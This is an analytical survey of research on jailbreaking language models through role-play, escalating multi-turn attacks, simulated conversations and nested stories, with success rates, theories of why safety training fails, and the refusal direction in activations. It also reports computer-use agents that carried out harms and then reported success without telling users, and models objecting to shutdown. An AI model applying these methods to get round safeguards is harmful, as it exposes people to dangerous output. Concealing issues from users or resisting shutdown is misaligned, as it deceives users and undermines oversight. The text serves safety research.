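*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), a Scale AI project, replaces the scripted defender with a real target. According to the paper, a person first jailbreaks one model so that it agrees to attack others, and that model can then attack any target, for any particular harm, without further human help. *LLM Self-Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), an entry in the software company Promptfoo's vulnerability database, explains that the attacker receives general jailbreaking strategies and refines its approach after each attempt. It adds that the target may be the same model from which the attacker was made.

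In that last case the two versions have the same weights but different contexts. Let c be the attacker's instructions, s the target's system message and h the conversation so far. The attacking copy draws its next message u from

P(u | c, h)

and the target draws its reply r from

P(r | s, h, u)

Unlike the characters in a script, the two copies don't share all of their input. The attacker never receives s, and the target never receives c, so the target isn't told that it is a character who gives in.

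When one model writes both the attacker and the defender, an argument that succeeds in the scene may fail against a real defender. Suppose a thief in a comic scene claims to be the regional manager, and the clerk hands over the discount code. The model wrote both the claim and the clerk's answer, so the scene shows only that the claim would work in a scene like this one. The shop's actual bot might reply that managers can look the code up themselves. A separate attacker could read that reply, then drop the claim or try another. A model writing both parts gets no such correction, because it is guessing what a clerk would say, and it keeps up the clerk's objections only as long as the story requires.

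Someone who only wants the forbidden answer doesn't care whether the clerk gives in realistically. If the model will write the scene, a script is the easier method because it needs only one prompt and one reply. A separate attacker helps when the model refuses, because it automates the rewording that DAN's users did by hand on Reddit.

The method also takes little human effort. According to *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, the prompts that turned Claude 3.5 Sonnet into an attacker also worked on the other models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper calls the method universal, meaning that the same prompt can turn many models into attackers. This differs from a universal jailbreak because each attacker then writes new prompts to suit its target. Earlier projects normally used private, uncensored models as attackers. If ordinary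 commercial models can be used instead, attackers can be as capable as the models they attack.

Reasoning models seem well suited to the attacker's role, because they can write out an analysis of the last refusal before composing the next message. ChatGPT's Red-LM did much the same in its private thoughts, but it analysed refusals that ChatGPT had made up. It may also be hard to train models to refuse this work, because developers themselves use models for legitimate red teaming, and an honest request for help with it can use the same words as a dishonest one, as with REDA's request for a safety briefing.

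Kim, Park and Choi (2025), in *Self-HarmLLM*, also ask whether a model can be used against itself. Their proof of concept, which they describe as a "toy-level exploratory study", uses few questions and few evaluators, so it can show at most that such an attack is possible.

Success rates for separate attackers need care, because an attacker that can try again has an advantage even if it learns nothing. If each attempt has probability q of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

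1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If attempts are independent, an attack that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time. REDA had only one attempt per question, so its success rates are not comparable with those of an attacker that had several. Real attempts are not independent, however. An attacker that reads the refusals should improve, but a target that has already refused several times in the same conversation may become more likely to refuse again. One could measure how much the feedback helps by giving a second attacker the same number of attempts without showing it the target's replies.

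## A whole conversation simulated in one prompt

Many attacks build up to the harmful request over several messages, each asking for slightly more than the last, which lets the attacker adjust to the target's replies. A single prompt can imitate such a conversation, either by having the model write one or by supplying an invented one. This takes fewer messages, but the attacker can't adjust the requests along the way.

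### Escalating over several messages

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It starts with a harmless question on a related subject, then repeatedly asks the model to build on what it has just written. At the shop, a customer might ask why shops give staff discounts, how the checkout recognises an employee, and then what an employee of this shop would type. Each question is a small step from the one before, and the last one doesn't mention a secret.

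The model's own answers also become part of the text it continues. Russinovich and colleagues tested how much this matters by trying to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The user asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of the word, and then for a paragraph using "it". This model's agreements usually began with "Sure" and its refusals with "I", so the researchers compared the probabilities of those two openings. The model had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to the last request after both histories, but a 17.3 per cent chance if the user had skipped the first. When the last message named the word instead of saying "it", the chance fell below 1 per cent.

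The second message also named the word, and the model almost always answered that message, so the word alone did not trigger the refusal. The researchers conclude that an attacker benefits from relying on the model's output rather than stating the task. But using "it" also makes the request less explicit, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. The test covers only one task and only the first word of each reply.

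The researchers then supplied the model's previous answer one sentence at a time. The chance of agreement generally rose with each sentence, but not when a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. It still reached 100 per cent when they left out the most influential sentence. *GRAF* (2025), which describes another multi-turn attack, also reports that safety warnings in earlier replies make later refusals more likely.

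Russinovich and colleagues automated Crescendo by having GPT-4 write the messages. They ran ten conversations per request, each with up to ten rounds. On 50 harmful requests, an average of 56 per cent of conversations succeeded against GPT-4 and 83 per cent against Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten conversations succeeded for 98 per cent of the requests against GPT-4 and 100 per cent against Gemini Pro.

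Escalation doesn't necessarily explain all of this success, because a longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86 per cent over five turns and 35 per cent for a single turn. Five independent attempts at 35 per cent would succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time, so extra attempts alone could account for much of the difference. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under equal limits on turns and retries. The limits and the choice of judge substantially changed which attack performed best.

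### Scenes within scenes

In *DeepInception*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prompted the model to write the whole sequence itself, as a story in which several characters each create a scene, the characters in those scenes do the same, and so on to a set depth. Each layer takes the harmful task a little further. As in Crescendo, the model builds on text it actually wrote, but the attacker cannot steer it between layers.

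The researchers compare this to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which many people gave what they thought were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and they describe the model as hypnotised. Their mathematical argument doesn't need the analogy, and is the same as for the two slots in a DAN prompt: a model may be very unlikely to write a harmful passage h straight after the request and still be likely to write it after a story s. To check this, the researchers measured the perplexity of harmful passages on Llama 2. For a passage of n tokens,

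perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(hᵢ | x, s, h₁ … hᵢ₋₁))

and a low value means that the model finds the text unsurprising. Perplexity was lower after a nested story than after the model's reply to a direct request. However, the replies to direct requests all seem to have been refusals, since they averaged the lowest possible harmfulness score. Harmful text is bound to look surprising after a refusal, so this comparison says little about nesting in particular.

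GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the headline results appear to give the average rating as a percentage of 5, so a model that refused everything would score 20 per cent. On this reading, GPT-4's own score of 41.6 per cent is an average rating of about 2.1, where a 2 means the reply gives only a warning or general information. Vicuna-7B averaged about 3.6.

On a second set of requests, the story alone scored between 22 and 23 per cent on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, barely above the score for total refusal. The scores rose to 70, 42 and 57 per cent when another model asked follow-up questions about the story, so most of the effect came from the real conversation after the prompt.

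Stories with several nested layers scored higher than stories with one, but stories with too many layers sometimes drifted from the original request. Adding characters helped only some of the time.

*SequentialBreak* (Saiem, Shanto and colleagues, 2024) retested DeepInception on 100 requests and reported true success rates of 92 per cent on Vicuna, 36 per cent on GPT-4o, 24 per cent on Gemma 2 and 8 per cent on Llama 3 8B. The paper's own attack hides the harmful request in a series of harmless ones. One version, like Red-Eval, has the model complete an unfinished conversation between two characters. Of the two templates for this version, one succeeded 99 per cent of the time on Llama 3 and the other 35 per cent.

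In a six-step game, Llama 3 answered the harmful request 2 per cent of the time when it came first and 59 to 80 per cent of the time when it came later. This suggests that, at least for some models, putting harmless steps first makes the model more likely to answer a harmful request, even within one prompt. Gemma 2 answered 76 per cent of the time even when the request came first.

### Recorded attacks rewritten as one prompt

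A more direct test is to turn successful multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *One-Shot is Enough* with a method called M2S, for "multi-turn to single-turn". They started with 537 successful jailbreak conversations that professional red-teamers had written by hand. Using simple rules, they combined the user's messages from each conversation into one prompt, in three formats: two kinds of list and a layout resembling computer code.

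M2S drops the target's replies altogether. If u₁ … uₙ are the user's messages and r₁ … rₙ the replies, the last reply in a real conversation comes from

P(rₙ | x, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, … uₙ)

while the flattened version draws one long reply r from

P(r | x, u₁, u₂, … uₙ)

where x now stands for whatever precedes the first message. The prompt asks for answers in order, so the model still writes its answers to the early questions before it reaches the last one. It therefore builds on its own words to some extent, but it has seen every question from the start.

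An automated judge scored each reply from 0 to 1. The researchers counted 0.25 or more as a success because this threshold best matched the verdicts of two human experts.

| Model | Original conversations | Each format separately | Best of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
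| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's main claim, that single prompts outperform the original conversations, comes from the last column, which uses the highest-scoring of three replies and so compares three attempts with one. Taken separately, the formats beat the original conversations in six of the twelve comparisons and did worse in the other six. Replies with the maximum harm score became rarer in ten of the twelve, so flattening a conversation into one prompt may make replies less detailed even when the model doesn't refuse. The formats did better on two further datasets, of 600 and 300 conversations, where they beat the originals in 16 of 24 comparisons, tied in two and lost in six.

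Putting a scripted conversation into a single prompt thus seems to make the attack only slightly less effective on average, and sometimes makes it more effective. But the test did not compare single prompts with a live attacker. The red-teamers had chosen each message in response to whichever model they were attacking at the time, and nobody adapted the messages to the four models tested, so the original conversations also lacked the advantage of adapting to the target's replies.

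Ha and colleagues also suggest that some tactics, such as telling the model to continue from its refusal, need a real exchange. This is plausible because a flattened prompt contains no refusal to continue from, but their data barely support it. Of the 18 cases with this tactic, ten scored high in both forms, one fell from a high score to zero when flattened into one prompt, and two rose from zero to a high score.

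Putting every message in one prompt may also make an attack easier to detect. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rated 66 per cent of the original conversations safe, but only 57 to 59 per cent of the single prompts in each format.

### Missing, imagined and real replies

*Jigsaw Puzzles* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tests three versions of an attack that splits a harmful question into harmless-looking fragments and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. The single-turn version puts all the fragments in one message. The pseudo-multi-turn version also uses one input, but formats it as a conversation, with typical replies that the researchers had collected from real runs. In the real multi-turn version, the model receives the fragments one at a time and writes its own replies. The researchers tried each of 189 questions five times and repeated the whole experiment three times.

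GPT-4o showed by far the largest gap between imagined and real replies. The jailbreak succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts with no replies, 18 per cent with imagined replies and 67 per cent in a real conversation. The success rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro rose more evenly, from 35 to 45 to 53 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 38 per cent with no replies to 89 per cent with imagined ones, slightly above the 87 per cent in a real conversation. The format made little difference for Llama 3.1 70B (88, 87 and 87 per cent) or GPT-4 Turbo (90, 92 and 94 per cent).

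With the attack's opening instructions, GPT-4 Turbo answered 92 per cent of the time even when the researchers sent the question whole, so the fragments and the replies could add little. The figures for GPT-4o-mini are the least reliable, because the automated judge agreed only moderately with the reference labels on that model's replies.

GPT-4o's result is harder to explain. A chat model receives any conversation as one string, so a faithful copy of a conversation should work about as well as the original. But this copy may have lacked the markers that identify real assistant turns. Yang and colleagues describe it as a single-turn input, and if the imagined replies were inside the user's message, GPT-4o may have treated them as quoted text.

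Another of their experiments fits this explanation. In real conversations, a model sometimes refused after the last fragment but before the signal to answer. The researchers replaced that refusal with an invented one-word reply in the assistant's turn and continued. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 67 to 86 per cent, while the other models' rates changed by about two points or less. But the replacement also gave the attack a second chance where it had failed, so the result is weak evidence about the markers. The technique also requires control over the conversation history, which developers have but users of an ordinary chat window usually don't.

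The imagined replies in this study were mostly short acknowledgements that the model was ready for the next fragment. They contained nothing harmful and didn't escalate, yet they more than doubled the success rate on GPT-4o-mini. A record of cooperation may be enough to make the model likely to keep cooperating, or the replies may have helped a small model keep the fragments in order.

### What an imagined partner cannot supply

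An imagined conversation keeps the order of the steps and the cooperative tone of a real one, and the invented replies never include a refusal or a warning unless the attacker writes one. But the attacker can't respond to the model's actual replies, and has to guess in advance which kind of conversation will work. Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, tried five styles of conversation on twelve models and found that each model had its own weak points. Conversations about solving a problem worked best on DeepSeek's chat model, with a success rate of 84 per cent, but on GPT-4o-mini requests for information did better, at 74 per cent against 68.

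Zhang and colleagues found that the way an attack writes its prompts accounted for most of the variation in success. Rewording refused prompts and deciding when to retry or start again brought moderate gains. Their strongest attack combined parts of Crescendo with parts of another method that also writes each message during the conversation. It beat both methods on 19 of 21 models.

An attacker who simulates a whole conversation in one prompt can't adjust to the model's replies along the way, but can recover some of that feedback by revising the prompt between attempts. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) had a program write simulated dialogues, send each one in a single call, score the reply and revise the most successful dialogues. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, the revised dialogues drew a nearly complete harmful answer for 90 per cent of 50 requests,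 against 56 per cent for Crescendo. The comparison favours the program because it could search for a dialogue that worked. A universal jailbreak from 2026, covered in a later section, was also developed from a transcript generator.

The researchers then sent the 40 most successful dialogues, unchanged, to models that had not been used in the search. The success rate was 70 per cent on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 17.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 40 dialogues had already fully succeeded on another model, so a newly written one would presumably succeed less often.

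## Why safety training gives way to a second character

These prompts don't change the model's weights, so the model that writes the careless clerk's line is the same one that refused a moment earlier. Some researchers attribute this to conflicts and gaps in safety training, others treat the model as a simulator of characters, and a recent account uses a psychological term for people who know that something is wrong and do it anyway. These explanations overlap, but they make different predictions about which prompts should work.

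### Conflicts and gaps in training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two faults, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Training teaches a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these objectives can compete. A prompt can exploit this by making a refusal an implausible continuation or a breach of an instruction that looks harmless. DAN does both by giving detailed instructions for playing the part and asking for replies that begin with the character's name. Writing the name is harmless, but a refusal is then unlikely to follow because the character never refuses.

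Mismatched generalization arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore be able to follow a harmful request written in a form that safety training never taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of harmful requests written in Base64, compared with 3 per cent of those in plain text. GPT-3.5, a less capable model, lacked this weakness because it mostly could not read Base64. Two-role prompts might exploit the same mismatch, since scripts, interviews and nested stories are common in pre-training text and perhaps rare among examples of refusal.

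The conflict is visible in the mathematics of training. Wei and colleagues point to the objective for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In simplified form, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × E[log π(z)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before reinforcement learning, and r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x. KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, and z is ordinary pre-training text. The weights β and γ are positive, so two of the three terms hold the model close to its earlier habits. Without the last term, the best possible π has a simple form:

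π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The odds of answering rather than refusing are therefore the odds before reinforcement learning, multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. As an invented example, suppose the earlier model was equally likely to answer or refuse a bare harmful request, and the reward for refusing divides the odds of an answer by 1,000. The trained model will answer about once in 1,000 attempts. Now suppose a wrapper makes refusals so out of place that the earlier odds are 200 to 1 in favour of answering. With the same reward, the trained model answers one time in six, and this increase is due to competing objectives. If the reward model was also trained on few such wrappers, and divides the odds by only 100, the trained model answers two times in three, and the further increase is due to mismatched generalization. An outsider who sees only the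 final rate can't tell how much each fault contributed.

Wei and colleagues tested their ideas on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. When they told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic acceptance, it gave harmful answers to 22 per cent of them. When the required opening was just "Hello!", the rate was 6 per cent. The rate was 25 per cent when the instructions ruled out the usual language of refusal, and zero when they invited apologies and caveats. The effect therefore depended on what the instructions said, not just on the prompt looking odd. The numbers are small, though, since 22 per cent of 32 is seven answers, and the enthusiastic opening never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The researchers also had no access to the models' training and describe their confirmation as indirect.

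Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained to refuse harmful role-play can still be jailbroken. AIM, which asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, succeeded on 97 per cent of the requests with GPT-3.5, 75 per cent with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. The other popular role-play prompts worked on Claude at most 9 per cent of the time. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless control question when it appeared inside these prompts, so it had apparently learned to reject the role-play format as well as harmful content. For every one of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested still worked on Claude.

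They argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the conflict is built into the objective and each new ability needs its own safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the second point with the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually may succeed when combined, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. Training choices clearly matter, though, since the simulated dialogues that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues transferred between models in 2026 worked four times as often on GPT-5 as on Claude Opus 4.7.

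### The model as a simulator

Competing objectives explain why instructions can defeat a refusal, but not why so many successful instructions involve a character. People who regard a language model as a simulator start their explanation with the character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chat model to a performer in improvised theatre. The model keeps a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than committing to one at the start, and each new line narrows that distribution.

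Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a more recent version of this view on Anthropic's alignment blog. In pre-training, a model learns to simulate people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. Each training example also carries evidence about what the Assistant is like. For a character c, a prompt x and a reply y,

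P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

This would explain emergent misalignment, a strange result in which a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. The broader change did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. In that case, writing it was a sign of obedience and little evidence of character.

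The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. If the user asked for a villain, a villainous line is weak evidence about the Assistant's character, and the model can write it and still be the usual Assistant in the next turn. But safety training that mainly shaped the Assistant may have little influence on what the villain says, so an attacker could get harmful answers from the villain without changing the Assistant's character.

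Safety training probably affects characters other than the Assistant to some extent. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues tested how well language models play characters at four moral levels. They suggest that models play villains badly because safety training conflicts with portraying them authentically. If training had changed only the Assistant, the villains should have stayed as convincing as before. A model that plays villains unconvincingly may also be harder to jailbreak with one, although an unconvincing villain can still give correct instructions for doing harm.

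Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains. Bad behaviour need not come from a coherent bad character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a language model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. A two-role prompt relies on that ability being intact, since a language model that confused its speakers would write both a strict clerk and a careless one poorly.

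### The Waluigi effect

The best-known application of the simulator view to jailbreaks is the "Waluigi effect", which Cleo Nardo described in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) on the forum LessWrong. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Waluigi is the evil counterpart of the hero Luigi. Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite.

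Nardo gives three reasons, which are meant as versions of one idea. Rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them: a forum that bans a topic probably has members who keep raising it. Stories that introduce a hero tend to supply a villain with the reverse traits. And a character takes a lot of information to specify, while its opposite takes only a little more. Nardo measures this information in bits, as

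S(c) = −log₂ P(c)

where P(c) is the probability the model gives to character c. A character with a probability of one in a million costs about 20 bits, and one with a probability of 5 per cent costs 4.3. The claim is that a precise description of the good character moves its double from the expensive end towards the cheap one.

A DAN prompt can conveniently define the double as whatever the assistant is not, but this claim goes further. If Nardo is right, the developer has already supplied most of what the attacker needs by training a well-defined assistant. Nardo calls DAN the perfect Waluigi to ChatGPT's training. On this view, many jailbreaks bring out a badly behaved character that was possible all along, rather than tricking a well-behaved one into misbehaving. They do this by addressing the model as people in fiction address such characters.

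In *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023), the LessWrong user fibonaccho argued that a character's opposite is not always clear. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist or a nihilist, and a model that must always speak English has no obvious opposite. Simple traits may not show the effect, because a model trained on internet text already has the concept of unkindness, and asking it to be kind should not make unkindness much easier to elicit. Fibonaccho also distinguished how probable a double is from how capable it is of bad behavior. This matters for jailbreaks because a character may be easy to elicit and still give useless instructions.

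### A hidden double in numbers

One of Nardo's conjectures concerns what happens once a double reveals itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scene contains a shop clerk who is either steadfast or a rebel pretending to be steadfast. Given the text so far, there is a 5 per cent chance that the clerk is a rebel. A customer asks for the discount code. A steadfast clerk would refuse with probability 0.9, and a rebel would refuse with probability 0.6 to stay hidden. Otherwise, either clerk would change the subject or break the rule by sharing the code.

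If the clerk refuses, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the rebel:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.030 / 0.885 ≈ 3%

The refusal is slight evidence of a steadfast clerk, since both kinds refuse most of the time. But suppose that the clerk's first line breaks the rule, which a steadfast clerk would do with probability 0.001 and a rebel with probability 0.3. Then the probability is

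(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.015 / 0.01595 ≈ 94%

If the clerk had refused once before the lapse, the probability of a rebel would still be 91 per cent. The chance that the next line breaks the rule rises from 1.6 per cent at the start of the scene to 28 per cent after one lapse. A lapse multiplies the odds of a rebel by 300, while a refusal cuts them by only a third, so the clerk would need about 14 refusals in a row to restore the original 5 per cent.

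If models work roughly like this, an attacker needs only one line that a well-behaved character would almost never say. A simulated exchange can supply that line, as long as the model treats it as the character's own words. This might be why invented replies can help an attack. But in the *Jigsaw Puzzles* experiments, even harmless acknowledgements helped with GPT-4o-mini, so invented replies can make a model more cooperative without suggesting a rebellious character.

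### What the replies got right

Nardo at first wrongly concluded that a long enough conversation will always end with the rebel in charge, because any line might expose the rebel and nothing can prove the clerk steadfast. A reply to the post pointed out that each line in which the clerk follows the rule makes the rebel less likely, so the danger shrinks as the conversation goes on. If a steadfast clerk never broke the rule, the chance of a lapse could not exceed the 5 per cent chance initially given to the rebel, however long the conversation ran.

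Other readers defended the conclusion by pointing out that a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so it eventually loses the early refusals that counted against the rebel. They argued that the rebel's probability therefore can't fall below some minimum, and that the model will lapse if the conversation is long enough. Nardo accepted part of both arguments and withdrew the claim that the switch is inevitable, noting that a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating a word forever.

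The claim that a model keeps playing the double once it starts also has weak support. Nardo relied on conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became polite again. But DAN's users found that ChatGPT kept reverting to the ordinary assistant, which seems to have been its more stable character in those months.

A deeper problem, which Nardo raised in the replies, is that a script can be divided into characters in more than one way. The scene above could involve two possible clerks, one of whom is a rebel, or a single clerk who starts out careful and becomes bolder after a first lapse. With suitable numbers, the two descriptions give every possible script the same probability. A jump from 1.6 to 28 per cent would therefore not be evidence for a hidden double over a single clerk who changes. Nardo admits that without some way to choose between such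 descriptions, the theory is ill-defined, arbitrary or trivial. Measurements of a model's internal states might provide one, if they showed separate representations of the two characters.

Readers were most critical of Nardo's claims about models after safety training. Nardo argued that reinforcement learning from human ratings can't remove a double that behaves well while people are watching, and may even favour it. But surviving training doesn't make a double stronger. The rebel clerk breaks the rule in 30 per cent of lines, so training that punishes lapses will mostly punish the rebel. A rebel that never lapsed during training would escape punishment, but would earn no more reward than a steadfast clerk. One critic asked how training would strengthen deceptive characters relative to honest ones. Nardo cited experiments in which models with more of this training made more worrying statements,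 such as objecting to being shut down, and offered an analogy in which bad characters learn to hide as training removes the others. The experiments may show a real side effect of training, but the analogy doesn't explain how training would strengthen the deceptive characters. The same critic noted that Bing's chatbot was rumoured to have had little or none of this training, in which case its rudeness isn't evidence against the training.

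A later paper puts part of the idea on a firmer footing. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a model as a blend of agents, each represented by a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes o:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Within this framework, Lee and colleagues prove that eliciting a benevolent persona induces an antagonistic counterpart. They also prove that bringing out the counterpart and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more, to a first approximation, than only reinforcing the benevolent persona. These theorems are about a mathematical model of agents, and whether a trained chatbot divides into such agents is an empirical question. They also don't show that Nardo's updating argument is correct, because the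 two blend characters differently. Bayesian updating averages the characters' probabilities, while Lee and colleagues multiply them, so one character that gives an outcome a near-zero probability can make it very unlikely in the blend.

### Noting the risk and answering anyway

A third explanation is moral disengagement, the psychological term for the ways in which people do things they consider wrong without feeling responsible, for instance by telling themselves that they were following orders or doing a job. *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin et al., 2026) applies the idea to role-play. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites it for the finding that models can comply with a harmful request in role even when they acknowledge the safety risk in the reasoning they write before answering. The role would then serve as an excuse, with the harm attributed to the character and the model responsible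 only for playing the character well.

If this is right, the model detects the harm but fails to act on it, so training it to detect more kinds of harm would achieve little. Training would have to reward it for acting on what it detects, if necessary by dropping the role.

Even without role-play, a model can recognise that a task is harmful and still carry it out. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks that are harmful only because of facts the agent comes across while doing them, each paired with a harmless version. The agents carried out between 18 and 51 per cent of the harms. In 81 to 89 per cent of the cases where they did so, they had answered, when asked about the same pages, that the task should stop. Some noted a potential safety issue in their reasoning but confirmed the action anyway, then reported success without telling the user about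 the issue.

These agents had no villain to play, so a role isn't necessary for this failure. Sometimes they seem to have lost track of the decisive fact rather than set it aside. At the moment of confirming, they judged that they should stop in 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks if the fact was on the page in front of them, but in only 2 to 14 per cent if they had read it earlier in an email. Something similar could happen with a jailbreak if a long script separates the model's note about the risk from the character's answer. The agents also judged poorly when they answered without thinking first, saying "stop" to 62 to 73 per cent of the harmful tasks but also to 38 to 44 per cent of the harmless ones.

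A model's reasoning is hard to read as a confession. *SEAM* warns that written reasoning need not reflect what actually drives an action. Fictional characters also often say that a plan is dangerous and then carry it out, so a model that continues such a story will write both the warning and the deed. Moral disengagement may therefore be a description of the text that a simulator produces, and a transcript alone would not show that the model had recognised the harm in any deeper sense.

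### Telling the explanations apart

All these accounts are consistent with a model answering through a second character when it would otherwise refuse. They disagree about how the model treats the harm. Mismatched generalization, in its simplest form, means that safety training is never triggered, so the model should answer without noting any risk. If the model's reasoning notes the risk, competing objectives or moral disengagement fit better. The same prompt can produce different results across models, depending on what each developer trained against.

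Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 a popular prompt that describes an evil confidant. The prompt failed on all 32 requests as a user message but succeeded on 53 per cent as a system message, even though the description of the character was the same. This fits competing objectives well, since training teaches models to give system messages more weight. A simulator theorist could reply that a model treats the system message as a more reliable narrator. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 against this well-known prompt in user messages, where it normally appears, so the comparison is at best suggestive about whether instructions or characters better explain the jailbreak.

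Yu and colleagues' deletions from the AIM prompt don't settle the matter either, since the character's immorality and the order never to refuse seemed to matter about equally. A cleaner experiment would vary the two independently, using one prompt with a character who would obviously answer but has no orders to, and another with an equally firm order but no character. If the character made no difference once the orders were equally firm, the simulator view would have little left to explain.

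The Waluigi effect predicts more specifically that opposition between the two characters helps a jailbreak. The personas in Shah and colleagues' study worked with no well-behaved assistant alongside them, which suggests that opposition isn't necessary. The dialogues that Bhardwaj and Poria had ChatGPT write are also hard to square with the prediction. They put an ethical bot opposite a scheming questioner, where the effect would make a harmful turn likely, yet they report that the bot generally stayed safe.

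A direct test would keep the request for a double the same but describe the good assistant in more detail. On Nardo's account, this should make the double easier to elicit. Another test would compare models before and after safety training. fibonaccho expects ChatGPT to produce a rebellious anti-OpenAI character more readily than an earlier OpenAI model would, not counting the effort of getting past the refusal. But a success rate mostly measures that effort, so a higher rate on the model without safety training would not refute the effect. Strong support would require a lower rate on that model.

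In the worked example, one revealing line causes nearly all of the change in the model's behavior. By contrast, in Russinovich and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence test on Llama 2, the chance of agreement mostly rose in steps, and even the most influential sentence wasn't essential. This looks more like the effect of accumulating context than the unmasking of a hidden character, although the test covered only a single request for a swear word.

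Testing for moral disengagement requires comparing a role with an equally forceful instruction that has no role. Researchers could give a reasoning model the same harmful requests in both forms and count how often it mentions the risk, and how often it then answers. If it mentions the risk less often when given a role, the role is hiding the harm. If it mentions the risk just as often but answers more often only when there is a character to blame, the character is serving as an excuse. If a plain instruction has the same effect, competing objectives are enough to explain it, and the psychological term adds little.

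## What changes inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a transcript whether a model registered the harm in a request before it began to reply. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, they can read the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the reply, then change those numbers and see whether the reply changes too. These experiments suggest that role-play often leaves the internal trace of a harmful request largely intact but weakens the refusal that would normally follow.

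### Activations and directions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The next layer updates each activation using information from earlier tokens. The final layer's activation for the newest token determines the probabilities for the next token.

An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. The usual way to find one is subtraction. At the shop, one could record activations for a hundred messages asking for the discount code and a hundred asking about delivery times, average each group, and take the difference:

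v = mean(a | code requests) − mean(a | delivery questions)

The projection (a · v) / |v| measures how far a new message's activation a lies in the direction of the code requests.

Subtraction gives a direction for any two groups of text, even if they differ only in length or punctuation. Researchers therefore also add v to the activations, or remove the part of them that lies along v, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

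### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the models' activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the template tokens after the instruction, which include the assistant-start tokens. This gave a candidate direction for each of those tokens at each layer, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on other instructions.

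Without intervention, the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Removing the direction made refusals much rarer, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

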